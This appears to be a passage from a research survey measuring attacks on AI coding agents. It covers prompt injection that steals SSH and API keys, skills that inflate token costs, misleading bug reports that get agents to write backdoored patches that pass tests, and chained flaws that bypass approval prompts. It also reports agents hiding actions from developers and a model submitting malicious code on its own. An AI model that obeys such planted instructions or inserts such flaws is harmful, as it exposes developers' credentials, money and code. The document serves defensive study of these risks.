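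Together, the six scanners flagged about 66% of the harmless repositories. The paper gives their combined accuracy as 81%, but the test set contained about six malicious tools for every harmless repository. If only 10 of every 1,000 tools in a directory were malicious, scanners with the same error rates would catch about nine of the ten and raise about 650 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 70 would be real.

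MalTool measures whether malicious tools work and whether scanners detect them. Estimating how often developers have keys stolen would also require data on how often people install such tools and how often agents call them.

### The same model at 1%, 17% and 96%

The models in the AIShellJack tests date from 2025, and newer ones resist many planted instructions much better. In the largest recent experiment, a public competition with prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In the coding scenarios, 2.51% of attempts succeeded. Across all scenarios, the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

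These percentages are low even though the contestants had more information than most real attackers, since they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action the model had to take. But the rules for success were also stricter than in AIShellJack, because the model had to take the harmful action and then conceal what had happened in its final message. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the conditions for the final message in about half of those, which gives 8.5%. The coding scenarios also included harms other than exfiltration, such as adding a backdoor, so 2.51% is not an exfiltration rate.

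Average success rates include many poor attempts, but an attacker can reuse an attack that has already worked. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of the successful attacks. Those that had originally worked against Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models. Attacks that had worked against the weakest models seldom succeeded against the strongest.

Two studies from October 2026 found higher rates. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports that ordinary indirect injections succeeded in 23.3% of cases against Codex with GPT-5.4 and in 16.7% against Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks that used the file holding Codex's standing instructions succeeded in more than 60% of cases. Agents are supposed to follow such files, which probably also helps explain the high rates in AIShellJack.

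In *CARI*, where the planted text is in program output, the agent sent an SSH key in 294 of 300 trials (98%). Attacks that read and sent an API key succeeded 94% of the time. Averaged over all the attacks in the study, the success rate was lowest against GPT-5.4-mini, at 86.3%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tested in all three experiments, and attacks on it succeeded 1.0% of the time in the competition, 16.7% in *AutoRedClaw* and 95.8% in *CARI*. None of these figures measures the model's vulnerability in general, because the experiments differed in design. The competition averaged over thousands of attempts of varying quality and required concealment, while *CARI* placed its instructions in output that the agent had to read and act on to do its job. The 1.0% figure is therefore weak evidence that a company can safely let its agents run unfamiliar code.

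The wording of the developer's request may also matter, although Liu and colleagues found that 15 to 19 of 20 attacks succeeded whatever the developer typed. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) reports larger differences in tests with poisoned repositories. When the task was to set up a project's working environment, attacks on Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded 17.5% of the time after a terse request and 37.5% after a vague one with typos. For Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 5.6% and 14.3%. Each figure seems to come from about 40 runs, so part of the difference could be chance.

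The newest models do better in their developers' own tests. According to the agency Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic found that adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an outside benchmark of indirect injection. Robustness in coding doesn't necessarily carry over to other work. VentureBeat reports that the older Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%.

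Attacks by real attackers have been less effective than those by researchers. Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text and found 43 attacks on other people's agents, including the one on Gemini CLI. They replayed all 43 against five models. Four followed none, while one small, fast model followed 19%. That model followed none after the researchers removed the hidden comments. Projects often choose small models to sort issue reports because they are cheap, and more than half of the 43 attacks targeted agents that do this kind of maintenance work.

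### One hundred trials, five success rates

Suppose a research team puts a test key in an agent's home directory, plants an instruction in a bug report and runs 100 trials. In 60 trials, the agent opens the file containing the key. In 40 of those, it then tries to send the key. In another 10, it uses the key to change a repository without trying to send it, and in the other 10 it does nothing more.

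Of the 40 attempts to send the key, a firewall blocks nine and faulty encoding ruins six, so 25 intact copies arrive. In 10 of those 25 trials, the agent's final message to the developer gives no hint of what happened. The team logs in successfully with 20 of the copies, and the other five fail because the keys have expired.

| What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|
| The agent reads the key | 60% |
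| The agent tries to send the key | 40% |
| A usable copy of the key arrives | 25% |
| A copy arrives and the agent conceals it | 10% |
| Someone uses the key, whether the attacker or the agent | 30% |

Each rate correctly describes the same 100 trials, and existing studies use counting rules close to those behind most of the rates. Hu and colleagues count credential harvesting once a tool has read the file, which would give 60%. Liu and colleagues count the command, which would give 40%. Dziemian and colleagues require concealment, which would give about 10%. If credential theft means the attacker obtains the key, the rate is 25%.

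More keys were used than reached the attacker, because in 10 trials the agent itself used a key on the attacker's behalf. These trials are credential abuse rather than credential theft, and a team that monitored only outgoing data would miss them.

The choice of measure also affects which defences appear to work. If the team blocks every outgoing channel, the share of keys that arrive falls from 25% to zero, but the agent still reads the key in 60% of trials. An experiment that counted only reads would show no benefit from the block. If the team instead makes keys expire after a few minutes, just as many copies arrive, but fewer of them work.

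The success rate also depends on the denominator researchers choose. In the competition, contestants could see the result of an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successful attacks were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The lower figure is closer to the chance that a given attempt works, while the higher one measures how often contestants were right to think they had succeeded.

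## Experiments on resource exhaustion

Researchers studying resource exhaustion often report how much more an attacked agent used than a normal one, whereas experiments on data theft mostly count how often an attack succeeds. The size of the loss matters as well as the success rate, because an attack that doubles a job's resource use is a nuisance, while one that multiplies it by a thousand may stop a company's work.

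### The machine and the model service

An attacker can exhaust either the machine that runs the agent's code or the service that runs the model. Code can use up the machine's processor time by computing endlessly, its memory by loading a huge file, its disk space by saving one download after another, or its process limit by starting ever more processes. The model service charges for tokens or limits them with a quota, and some tools charge for each call. An attacker can run up these charges or use up the quota by getting the agent to take more turns, read longer inputs or write longer outputs.

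The owner of a container can limit its processor time, memory, disk space and number of processes. These limits protect the host but don't cap spending on the model, because the model usually runs on the vendor's computers. An agent in a container with one processor core and 2 GB of memory can cost as much in model fees as an agent on a large server. Blocking network access for the agent's commands doesn't cap this spending either, since the harness still has to reach the model.

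Limits on machine resources are often incomplete too. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agents and found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of them. These flaws let a remote user exhaust resources such as memory or disk space. The paper classifies resources by whether the agent releases them after one request, at the end of the session, or never. One agent stopped every download after 30 seconds, which capped each file at about 300 MB, and limited the number of turns per session. But it never deleted the files, so a user could keep opening new sessions until the disk was full. A hundred sessions with one 300 MB download each would leave about 30 GB. A limit on total disk space would protect the host, but the agent might stop working when it reached the limit.

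### Why long loops are expensive

Because each call resends the conversation so far, the total input grows much faster than the conversation. If each turn adds k tokens, the first call processes k tokens, the second 2k and the nth nk, for a total of k·n(n+1)/2. At 2,000 tokens per turn, a 200-turn conversation contains 400,000 tokens but requires 40.2 million input tokens. Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total, unless the harness shortens the conversation as it runs.

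Caching makes this repetition cheaper because the provider stores its work on the start of a prompt and charges less when the next prompt begins the same way. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million ordinary input tokens, $5 per million written to the cache and $0.20 per million read from it. Without caching, the 40.2 million tokens would cost about $161. If the earlier text were always in the cache, the agent would write 400,000 tokens and read 39.8 million, for about $10. The cost would still grow roughly with the square of the number of turns.

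By default, this cache expires after five minutes without use, so after a slow test run, the whole conversation can be billed at the write price on the next call. If that happened on every turn, the job would cost about $201, more than it would without caching.

Agents spend a lot on rereading their context even when no one is attacking them. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran agents with eight models on 500 real software problems. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, cache reads made up a larger share of the cost than any other kind of token at every stage, although Anthropic charges 50 times as much for an output token as for a token read from the cache.

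### CIRCLE and the code interpreter

*Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) tested whether models would run code that strains the machine. CIRCLE is a set of 1,260 prompts for code interpreters that model providers host themselves, divided equally among processor time, memory and disk space. Sixty direct prompts state only the demanding task. The other 1,200 are indirect and pair each of 60 tasks with 20 cover stories, such as a need to calibrate a company's test servers.

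Chua ran the prompts on seven models from OpenAI and Google, all now old, and had another model classify the results. The table gives percentages of prompts.

| Model | Refused | Asked a question or offered a safer task | Wrote inadequate code | Completed the task | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6 | 15.8 | 37.9 | 16.4 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.0 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 20.3 | 53.0 |
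| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8 | 2.1 | 8.3 | 19.8 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0 | 26.9 | 10.8 | 40.5 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6 | 39.2 | 6.3 | 38.2 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5 | 20.2 | 18.7 | 43.7 | 17.0 |
| o4-mini | 7.1 | 2.0 | 8.5 | 70.2 | 12.2 |

Refusals were rare, and o4-mini, which refused most often, also completed the most tasks. But completing a task did not necessarily cause harm, because Chua kept the demands within the usual limits of such interpreters, such as 1 to 2 GB of memory. A timeout may even mean that a limit worked. Google stops code after 30 seconds, which probably explains many of the Gemini timeouts. CIRCLE measures whether models will run heavy code, but not whether that code disrupts service for anyone.

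Chua concludes that indirect prompts substantially weaken models' defences, but the evidence is mixed. In the paper's general comparison, models completed 25.0% of direct prompts and 16.0% of indirect ones, while 6.7% of direct prompts and 29.3% of indirect ones timed out. These figures match the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash alone. That model either completed or timed out on 32% of direct prompts and 45% of indirect ones, so the indirect prompts did lead to more resource-heavy code. But they didn't overcome any refusals, because the model refused none of the direct prompts.

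Gemini 2.5 Pro fits the conclusion better, refusing 13% of direct prompts and 4% of indirect ones, but o4-mini refused indirect prompts more often than direct ones. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 sets of malicious prompts, repeats the claim that indirect wording weakens refusal "across the board", which overstates these results.

### Agents that finish the job at a much higher price

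An attack on the model service is harder to notice if the agent still does its work. Two experiments from 2026 tested this kind of attack using skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.

In *SkillBloat*, Zheng and Chen (2026) rewrote 50 real skills for coding agents to require needless checks, retries and reports. They tested Claude Code with two GLM models, and Codex with GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.5. For each skill, a language model wrote 15 malicious versions, then refined the most expensive one five times based on how the agent had responded.

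In one task, Codex with GPT-5.5 had to sort the experiences in a meditation log into four categories. With the original skill, the agent ran 3 commands and cost $0.21. With the most expensive malicious version, it ran 28 commands, made 10 file edits and cost $5.41. Another model judged that the attacked agent had still completed the task.

Across the four set-ups, the most token-intensive version of each skill used on average 5.4 to 10.1 times as many tokens as the original, and the highest single ratio was 75.9. The task completion rate fell from 94% to 88% with GPT-5.5 and rose slightly with the other three models. Picking the most token-intensive of about 20 versions could exaggerate the effect, because some runs use many tokens by chance. But when Zheng and Chen reused ten of the finished skills on new inputs, the skills kept on average 92% of their amplification, so chance probably explains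 little of the increase. For all 50 tasks with GPT-5.5, the estimated total cost rose about 3.5 times, from $133 to $464. This is less than the average amplification of 6.0, probably because the highest ratios came from cheap tasks.

*Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a malicious skill in a full installation of OpenClaw, the open-source agent. The skill made the agent repeat a fake verification procedure that required long lists of numbers before giving it the answer. This used 2.7 to 16.4 times as many input tokens as a normal request. The models soon wrote scripts to produce the lists, which kept their output short, but they still had to reread the growing conversation at every step. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most demanding version raised the cost from about 2 cents to 29 cents. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it raised the cost from 19 cents to about $1.01, and the agent failed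 to return the expected answer.

Both experiments calculated costs at list prices without the discount for cached tokens, so actual bills could be lower.

### What an amplification figure compares

Amplification is a job's resource use under attack divided by its normal resource use. If a job normally costs $0.50 and an attack raises that to $4, the amplification is 8. Researchers can measure resource use in input tokens, output tokens or money, and they differ in what they call normal.

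*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a malicious MCP server with a similar fake procedure increased output by a factor of up to 658, from 87 tokens to 57,255. At the current price of Claude Opus 5.5, that output costs about $1.15. The ratio is so large mainly because the normal answer was so short. Zhou and colleagues also used a simulator with simple one-tool jobs, whereas OpenClaw reads thousands of tokens of standing instructions even for a normal request.

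*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that return padded results and prompt the agent to fetch more. Its highest figure, 14,293, is the input over a whole session divided by the input of the first call. This ratio is high for any long session, even without an attacker; it would be 20,100 for the harmless 200-turn example above. In a separate test that compared attacked and harmless sessions of four turns each, the attacks raised the cost by at most 31%. That test probably understates the danger, because it prevents the attacker from adding turns.

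| Experiment | Cost measured | Normal cost | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and Chen | All tokens, costliest of about 20 versions | Same task with the original skill | 5.4 to 10.1 on average, 75.9 at most |
| Dong and colleagues | Input tokens | A normal request to the same model | 2.7 to 16.4 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Output tokens | Same request with the harmless server | 66 to 658 |
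| Zhang and colleagues, whole sessions | Input tokens | First call of the same session | Up to 14,293 |
| Zhang and colleagues, four turns | Money | Harmless session of four turns | 0.88 to 1.31 |

The first row is the most useful for a company estimating its losses, because it compares the same coding tasks with and without the attack. The company still needs the normal cost in dollars as well as the ratio.

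### Accidental loops and lost data

A high bill is weak evidence of an attack. Bai and colleagues ran each problem four times per model, and on average the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem. In the expensive runs, the models often opened and edited the same files repeatedly, much like the needless checks in a malicious skill. All the models also tended to use more tokens on problems that none of them could solve, perhaps because they couldn't detect when to stop.

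A user's request can also cause the waste. *NaturalSloth* (Chen, Li and colleagues) found that ordinary-looking instructions for impractical tasks can make a model generate far too much text. The same request could come from an attacker or from someone who didn't think it through. An incident record should list the effect as resource exhaustion in both cases, and the attacker as "none" unless an investigator finds planted instructions, a malicious tool or a hostile user. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, puts endless tool loops and repeated calls to expensive services in a single entry, which is convenient for setting limits but doesn't separate accidents from attacks.

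A test run can help the investigator estimate the normal cost more accurately. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), using a single 11-cent run to predict spending on other versions of the same task reduced the typical error from 161% to 36%.

Whether an attack counts as resource exhaustion or data destruction depends on what happens after it stops. If a program fills the disk, the owner can delete the unwanted files and carry on, but stopping a program that has deleted the customer database doesn't bring the records back. One attack can do both, for example when a full disk interrupts another program and leaves its file incomplete. The record should then list the damaged file separately. Exhaustion can also be a side effect, as in some of the sandbox crashes during escape attempts.

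### Gaps in the research

Resource exhaustion has attracted less research than data theft, although OWASP has moved Unbounded Consumption up its 2026 list. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* calls the abuse that CIRCLE tests "previously under-measured". One likely reason is that a wasted hour of computing seems less serious than a stolen key. Experiments also cost money because they use up resources by design. When Chua ran CIRCLE, OpenAI charged about 3 cents per interpreter session, or $30 for 1,000 tests, excluding tokens.

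Common monitoring tools also look for dangerous content, which an attack that drains tokens doesn't have to contain. Zhou and colleagues tested two safety models that read the agent's whole record, and a prompt that told the agent to check its own behaviour. Each of the three flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks.

Zheng and Chen tested a cap on single tasks, which stopped the agent once it had written twice its normal output. Average amplification fell to between 1.2 and 1.4, but the agents completed only 48% to 68% of their tasks. A cap can therefore turn a loss of money into a loss of availability. The experiments provide little evidence about billing caps on a company's whole account, where one drained agent could use up the allowance for everyone else.

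Most of the experiments also don't measure how attacks affect other customers of a shared model service. Zhou and colleagues came closest by running a harmless job on the same eight GPUs as the attacked agent, and the job's speed fell by about half. A large commercial service might spread the load better, but researchers can't test that on real customers without risking the harm they want to measure.

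Dong and colleagues switched off OpenClaw's scheduled runs to avoid large bills, and their results cover only single requests. An agent that starts itself every hour could trigger the same malicious skill overnight, when nobody is watching.

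## Experiments on backdoor insertion

A backdoor, a hidden means of access or misbehaviour, may do nothing for months, so researchers check whether it is in place and would work rather than waiting for damage. What they have to examine depends on where the backdoor is.

### Three places for a backdoor

An attacker who steers a coding agent can make it insert a backdoor into the software it writes, the developer's environment, or its own rules, memory or plugins. A backdoor trained into the model, by contrast, exists before any developer uses the agent.

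| Where the backdoor is | Example | What a check has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Software the agent writes | A hidden condition in a web shop's payment code | The change to the code, compared with what the developer asked for |
| The developer's environment | An extra login key, or a command in a shell startup file | Files and settings outside the project, compared with a known good copy |
| The agent's rules, memory or plugins | A sentence in a rule file that tells the agent to leave out a security check | The text the agent loads in each session, and the code of its plugins |
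| The model's weights | A phrase that makes the model write unsafe code | The model's behaviour on many inputs, and the source of its weights and training data |

Code reviewers see only the project's files, so even careful ones will not notice a new login key in the developer's home directory. A scanner that looks for dangerous functions will miss a malicious rule file written in plain English. The same rule file can be an entry route in one session and a backdoor afterwards, because the agent reloads it every session until someone removes it.

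Reviewers can't find a backdoor by reading a model's weights the way they would read code. Testers have to run the model on many inputs, and they may never try the phrase that triggers the bad behaviour. But Chen, He and colleagues point out in *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* (2025) that planting a backdoor requires access to the training process, which attackers rarely have.

An attacker who can only plant text or files can reach the other three places. Most of the large experiments concern product code. AIShellJack's 62.7% success rate for persistence gives some indication of the risk to the developer's environment. Researchers have also studied poisoned memory, tools and configuration files, but usually as ways to steer an agent. They have seldom tested how long a backdoor there survives.

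### Asking agents to run risky code

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark for agents that run code. Its 4,050 test cases cover 25 risk scenarios in eight domains, such as operating systems, file systems and program logic. Twelve scenarios come from earlier safety tests and 13 from the CWE catalogue of weaknesses. Each case gives the agent a risky task, written as code, a short summary or a detailed description. The agent works in a container, and a script checks the agent's answer, the program's output and often the container itself to determine whether the agent refused, tried and failed, or caused the harm.

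The team tested 19 agents, which combined three agent frameworks with various models that are now old. The agents refused risky operating-system actions, such as deleting the file that lists user accounts, more often than they refused to run subtly flawed code, such as a program that handles random numbers insecurely. They also refused less often when the request was in ordinary language instead of code. Some refusals probably depended on obvious clues, because the agents refused less often when the team replaced web addresses containing words like "malicious" with random characters.

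RedCode provides indirect evidence on backdoors. The agents it tested overlooked subtle flaws, the kind an attacker would choose for a backdoor in a product. But the user openly asks for the risky action, so the benchmark doesn't test planted text, and the agents run flawed programs in a container rather than adding flaws to a product. In the scenario closest to a backdoor, the user asks the agent to add a risky alias (a shortcut for a command) to a shell startup file.

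RedCode's prompts are also fixed, and an agent that refuses one wording may accept another. *RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for wordings that the target accepts. Its attacking agent looks up similar attacks that succeeded before, chooses among several tools for rewriting the request, sends the result to the target and uses the outcome to plan its next attempt. One tool proposes different code with the same function. In one example, the target refused to delete a protected file by the usual method, then deleted it by a less common one. RedCodeAgent also replaced revealing words, for example changing "dangerous alias" to "customized alias".

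The experiment used 810 cases from an expanded set of 27 scenarios. Against OpenCodeInterpreter, an open-source agent, the fixed prompts succeeded in 55.5% of cases and RedCodeAgent in 72.5%. Against an agent built on ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning with actions, the rates were 56.7% and 75.9%. RedCodeAgent also succeeded where the fixed prompts and every competing method had failed, in 82 cases against OpenCodeInterpreter and 78 against the ReAct agent. Without RedCodeAgent, the tests would have missed a vulnerability in about one case in ten for each agent.

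Extra attempts probably explain only part of this. When Guo and colleagues gave the best competing method up to three rounds against OpenCodeInterpreter, its success rate rose only from 54.7% to 59.1%. Such methods can even leave the attacker worse off, because they try to prevent refusals without ensuring that the resulting code works.

### Why a backdoor can pass every test

Suppose the stranger who reports the web shop's crash on accented names also asks for a way to complete trial orders without a card, and says support staff have lost this feature. The agent fixes the crash. It also changes the payment code to treat an order as paid if the delivery note contains a certain eight-letter string.

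The project's 200 tests check that names with and without accents work, that valid cards go through and that invalid cards fail. No test uses the secret string, so the new condition never applies and every test passes. The patch also fixes the reported crash, which makes it look like good work.

More tests of the same kind would hardly help. There are about 209 billion eight-letter strings, so a million random guesses would have roughly a 1 in 209,000 chance of including the right one. The tests show that the shop handles the orders the test writers thought of, and they had no reason to think of this one. A coverage report, which lists the lines that no test has run, would include the payment shortcut, but in a large project it might also include thousands of harmless lines.

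The danger is greatest in projects that merge changes automatically once the tests pass. Even a patch that changes the right code may leave the vulnerability in place. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an agent's patch that added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the original call that runs a shell command.

### Misleading bug reports

In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025) wrote 51 malicious bug reports for copies of five well-known Python projects. They gave the reports to SWE-agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and is an open-source agent that repairs software. The agent produced a patch every time, and 46 patches (90%) did what the attacker wanted.

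That figure includes 13 reports that only wasted the project's time. Of the 38 aimed at security, 33 (87%) succeeded. Fourteen tried to get the agent to add insecure code, and ten succeeded. Another ten targeted the project's automated test system, and all of them produced code that could leak secrets or run remote commands there. The other 14 asked the agent to undo an earlier security fix, usually by complaining that it had broken something useful, and 13 succeeded.

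The patch caused no new test failures for 24 of the 38 security-related reports. The published counts imply that between 19 and 24 patches (50% to 63%) both achieved the attacker's goal and caused no new failures. The tests caught patches that undid a fix most often, with 7 of 14 clearly failing. Generating a report cost about 0.03 cents, and running the agent on it cost 87 cents on average.

Several other experiments use SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from open-source Python projects, each with tests that show whether a patch fixes it. Chen and colleagues started from 300 of these bug reports and added false details, such as an invented error message. The details led the agent to write a vulnerable branch that runs only when the input contains a particular string. A program checked whether the agent had written the branch and revised the report if it had not.

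The experiments covered 12 combinations of three agents and five models. Between 71% and 91% of the patches that fixed the original bug also contained the vulnerability. The 91% rate came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fixed only 11% of the bugs, so about 10% of its tasks ended in a working but vulnerable patch. Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent had a lower rate, 87%, but fixed 45% of the bugs, so about 39% of its tasks ended in such a patch, which makes it more dangerous for a project that accepts any patch that passes. Attempts to trigger the vulnerabilities succeeded in 10% to 73% of the correct patches, depending on the combination. These are minimum figures because only a limited set of inputs was tried.

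Attackers may be able to insert vulnerabilities without using false error messages. In *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2026) added a few lines of friendly advice to real bug reports, such as a suggestion to log more information for debugging. They tested GPT-5 mini in OpenHands, another open-source agent, with one attempt per bug. When the goal was to make the software expose sensitive information, 40.7% of attempts succeeded with patches that passed all the tests.

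In a further test, Peng and colleagues forced the agent's intermediate steps to match those recorded in a run without the malicious advice. With the model Kimi K2, the information-exposure attack still succeeded 47.5% of the time, compared with 54.2% without this constraint. A monitor that checked only the agent's searches and commands would have found an ordinary repair, because the difference appeared in the final patch.

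Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the strictest definition of success in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*. They required a patch to pass the tests, contain the intended vulnerability and connect it to code that the program runs. They also tried to activate the vulnerabilities in a container. Their benchmark has 750 misleading reports, made by applying five types of attack to 150 real bugs. Attacks on a small version of SWE-agent succeeded 52.5% of the time with GPT-5 mini, 54.0% with MiniMax-M2.5 and 48.5% with a DeepSeek model.

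The experiments included only reports that had already led Gemini 2.5 Pro to insert the vulnerability, so these are success rates for selected attacks. Selection also explains the most alarming result, in which Claude Opus 4.5 produced a vulnerable patch that passed the tests in 85.4% of cases. It was tested only on the 206 reports that had fooled all three other models.

Trad and colleagues also reran part of the experiment by Chen and colleagues with their three models, and the attacks succeeded only 18.8% to 26.4% of the time. They had to reconstruct many of the misleading reports, so the lower rates may be due to less effective reports as well as different models.

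### Backdoors that start in the repository

An attacker can also plant malicious code in a project's own files, for example by getting a change merged as an outside contributor or by taking over a maintainer's account. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou et al., 2026) automates this attack. Its system watches an agent do a normal task, finds code that the agent is likely to run, and hides malicious code where a security reviewer would be least suspicious. If the agent notices the malicious code, the system uses the agent's explanation to improve the disguise and tries again.

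In tests on four agents, each with its own model, the system planted a lasting backdoor in the project's code in 130 of 136 cases (96%). Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 failed to stop any of the 34 attacks on it. Data exfiltration succeeded in only 56% of cases, probably because the code had to contact an outside address, which looks suspicious, whereas a backdoor can remain inactive in the code.

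The attacker needed about five trials per case and could observe the target's reasoning. An outsider attacking a company's private agent would rarely see that much. When Yang and colleagues replayed the successful backdoor attacks on other agents and models, about 36% worked. An attacker who can practise on a copy of the target's agent is therefore much more dangerous than one who has to guess which agent the company uses.

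| Experiment | Agents and models | Attacks or tasks | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Przymus and colleagues | SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 38 security-related reports | The patch does what the attacker wanted | 87% |
| Chen and colleagues | 12 combinations of 3 agents and 5 models | 300 bugs | A patch that fixes the bug also contains the vulnerability | 71% to 91% |
| Peng and colleagues | OpenHands with GPT-5 mini | SWE-bench bugs | The patch passes the tests and exposes information | 40.7% |
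| Trad and colleagues | A small version of SWE-agent with 3 models | 750 reports | The patch passes the tests and contains a connected vulnerability | 48.5% to 54.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | 4 agents, each with its own model | 136 cases | At least one of several trials plants a backdoor | 96% |

The percentages cannot be used to rank the attacks, because Chen and colleagues exclude every bug the agent failed to fix, and Yang and colleagues let the attacker keep trying. Even so, all five experiments found high rates with agents doing routine work.

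### Whether better models help

Trad and colleagues suggest that better coding models may be easier to fool because they follow instructions more closely, including an attacker's. Peng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 mini had the highest average success rates among the four models they tested. The 85.4% attack success rate for Opus 4.5 is weak support for this idea because the researchers had selected the reports for their effectiveness.

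The results from poisoned repositories are more encouraging. Across matched replays of all four kinds of attack that Yang and colleagues tested, the average success rate was 55.7% against GLM-5.2 and 28.4% against its successor, GLM-5.3. Of the 130 backdoor attacks, 27 (21%) succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. But one larger DeepSeek model did worse than a smaller one. Changing the model shifted the average rates by 22 to 31 percentage points, while changing the harness shifted them by at most about 9.

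These findings may be compatible, because the attacks exploit different weaknesses. An attacker who writes a misleading bug report openly requests the flaw, so a model that carefully carries out every request will include it. Resisting a poisoned repository requires the model to detect hidden code that nobody mentioned, and a more capable model may be better at that. Better resistance to hidden code is therefore not good evidence that a model will flag an insecure feature request.

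### A planted flaw or an honest mistake

Agents write insecure code even without an attacker. Peng and colleagues examined patches that four models wrote for ordinary bug reports. Among the patches that passed all the tests, 4.3% to 6.0% contained a security weakness. The rate can be much higher in work where security matters more. SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 Python tasks, tests function and security separately. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that the open-source agent OpenCode, using GPT-5.4, passed the functional tests on 93% of these tasks but the security tests on only 28%.

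An attack success rate can include flaws that would have appeared without the attack. In one comparison by Peng and colleagues, Kimi K2 exposed sensitive information in 54.2% of cases with the malicious advice and 0.8% without it, so the advice caused nearly all of these flaws. For Qwen3-Coder, the rates were 19.0% and 9.5%, so about half of the flaws counted as successful attacks would probably have appeared anyway.

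A person whose advice leads an agent to write a flaw may have meant well. For example, a developer can copy bad advice from a tutorial into a bug report, in the same words an attacker might have used. The code may not reveal intent either, because an agent that undoes a security fix can restore lines that the project's own developers wrote in good faith before anyone knew they were unsafe. In one test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model submitted malicious code to a real project with no outside attacker involved.

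Automated reviewers also have difficulty detecting these attacks. Trad and colleagues gave language models the bug report, the patch and a code scanner's findings, and asked them to identify malicious requests. They then examined 600 attacks that the models had missed. In 359, the model had accepted the harmful code as part of a normal repair or feature. In another 161, it had looked for an explicit statement of malicious intent, which a competent attacker would not include.

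An investigator can learn more from the history of a change than from the code. The bug report may contain a request unrelated to the bug, and the agent's log may show what led it to write a suspicious line. The investigator can also run the agent several times with and without a suspicious passage in its input. If the flaw in the code appears only when the passage is present, the passage probably caused it, although its author's motive may remain unknown.

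The team has to repair the code in any case. If it suspects that someone planted the flaw, it should also examine everything else that person has submitted.

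## Flaws found by testing coding products

Most of the experiments above ran many attacks and reported the share that worked. Researchers who test commercial coding products usually want one attack that works on software people already use. When they find one, they report the flaw to the vendor, which may confirm it and release a patch. Such a finding is strong evidence that an attack is possible, but it gives no success rate, because researchers seldom say how many other attacks they tried.

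Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, reported a flaw in OpenAI's Codex on 7 January 2026 through Bugcrowd, which receives such reports on behalf of vendors. According to *GitPwned* (Fogel, 2026), Bugcrowd's staff could not reproduce the attack at first because the model refused to follow the planted instruction. Pillar replied that a model might refuse nine times and comply on the tenth. OpenAI later confirmed the flaw, rated its severity 8.6 out of 10, and released a patch on 4 February.

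Pillar was testing whether Codex could contain an agent that had already followed a malicious instruction, so those refusals didn't matter. A benchmark would have counted them as failed attacks.

### Small weaknesses joined into an attack

In *Takedown* (September 2025), Lee, Kim and colleagues examined eight widely used coding agents, which they left unnamed because vendors were still dealing with the flaws they found. They intercepted the messages between each agent and its model, and read or reverse-engineered the agents' code where they could. They looked for weaknesses in each part of an agent and then tried to combine them.

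They list 15 security issues across five of the agents. Five of the 15 are mistakes in how an agent checks a command line, which can let a forbidden command run alongside a permitted one. Others involve approval prompts, access to files outside the project, or tools the agent could still call after the user disabled them.

By combining weaknesses, Lee and colleagues ran commands of their choice through five agents and took files from anywhere on the machine through four. These attacks worked in the default settings, and the developer did not have to approve anything. Three examples show how little each weakness had to contribute:

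- One agent kept the setting that turns off approval prompts in the project folder, where the agent could write. Text on a web page told the agent to change the setting and then run a command. The Copilot flaw CVE-2025-53773 worked in much the same way.
- Another agent let the model decide whether a command needed approval. The attacker hid an instruction in a file name, and the agent put the names of all the project's files into its prompt. The instruction told the model to mark the command as not needing approval.
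- A third agent could read files outside the project and draw diagrams. A bug report told it to read an access key and draw a diagram containing an image whose web address included the key. The key left the machine when the agent's display tried to load the image.

The third attack is both data exfiltration and credential theft. The other two result in "arbitrary command execution", in the paper's terms. This fits none of the five classes because it describes what an attacker can do rather than the resulting harm.

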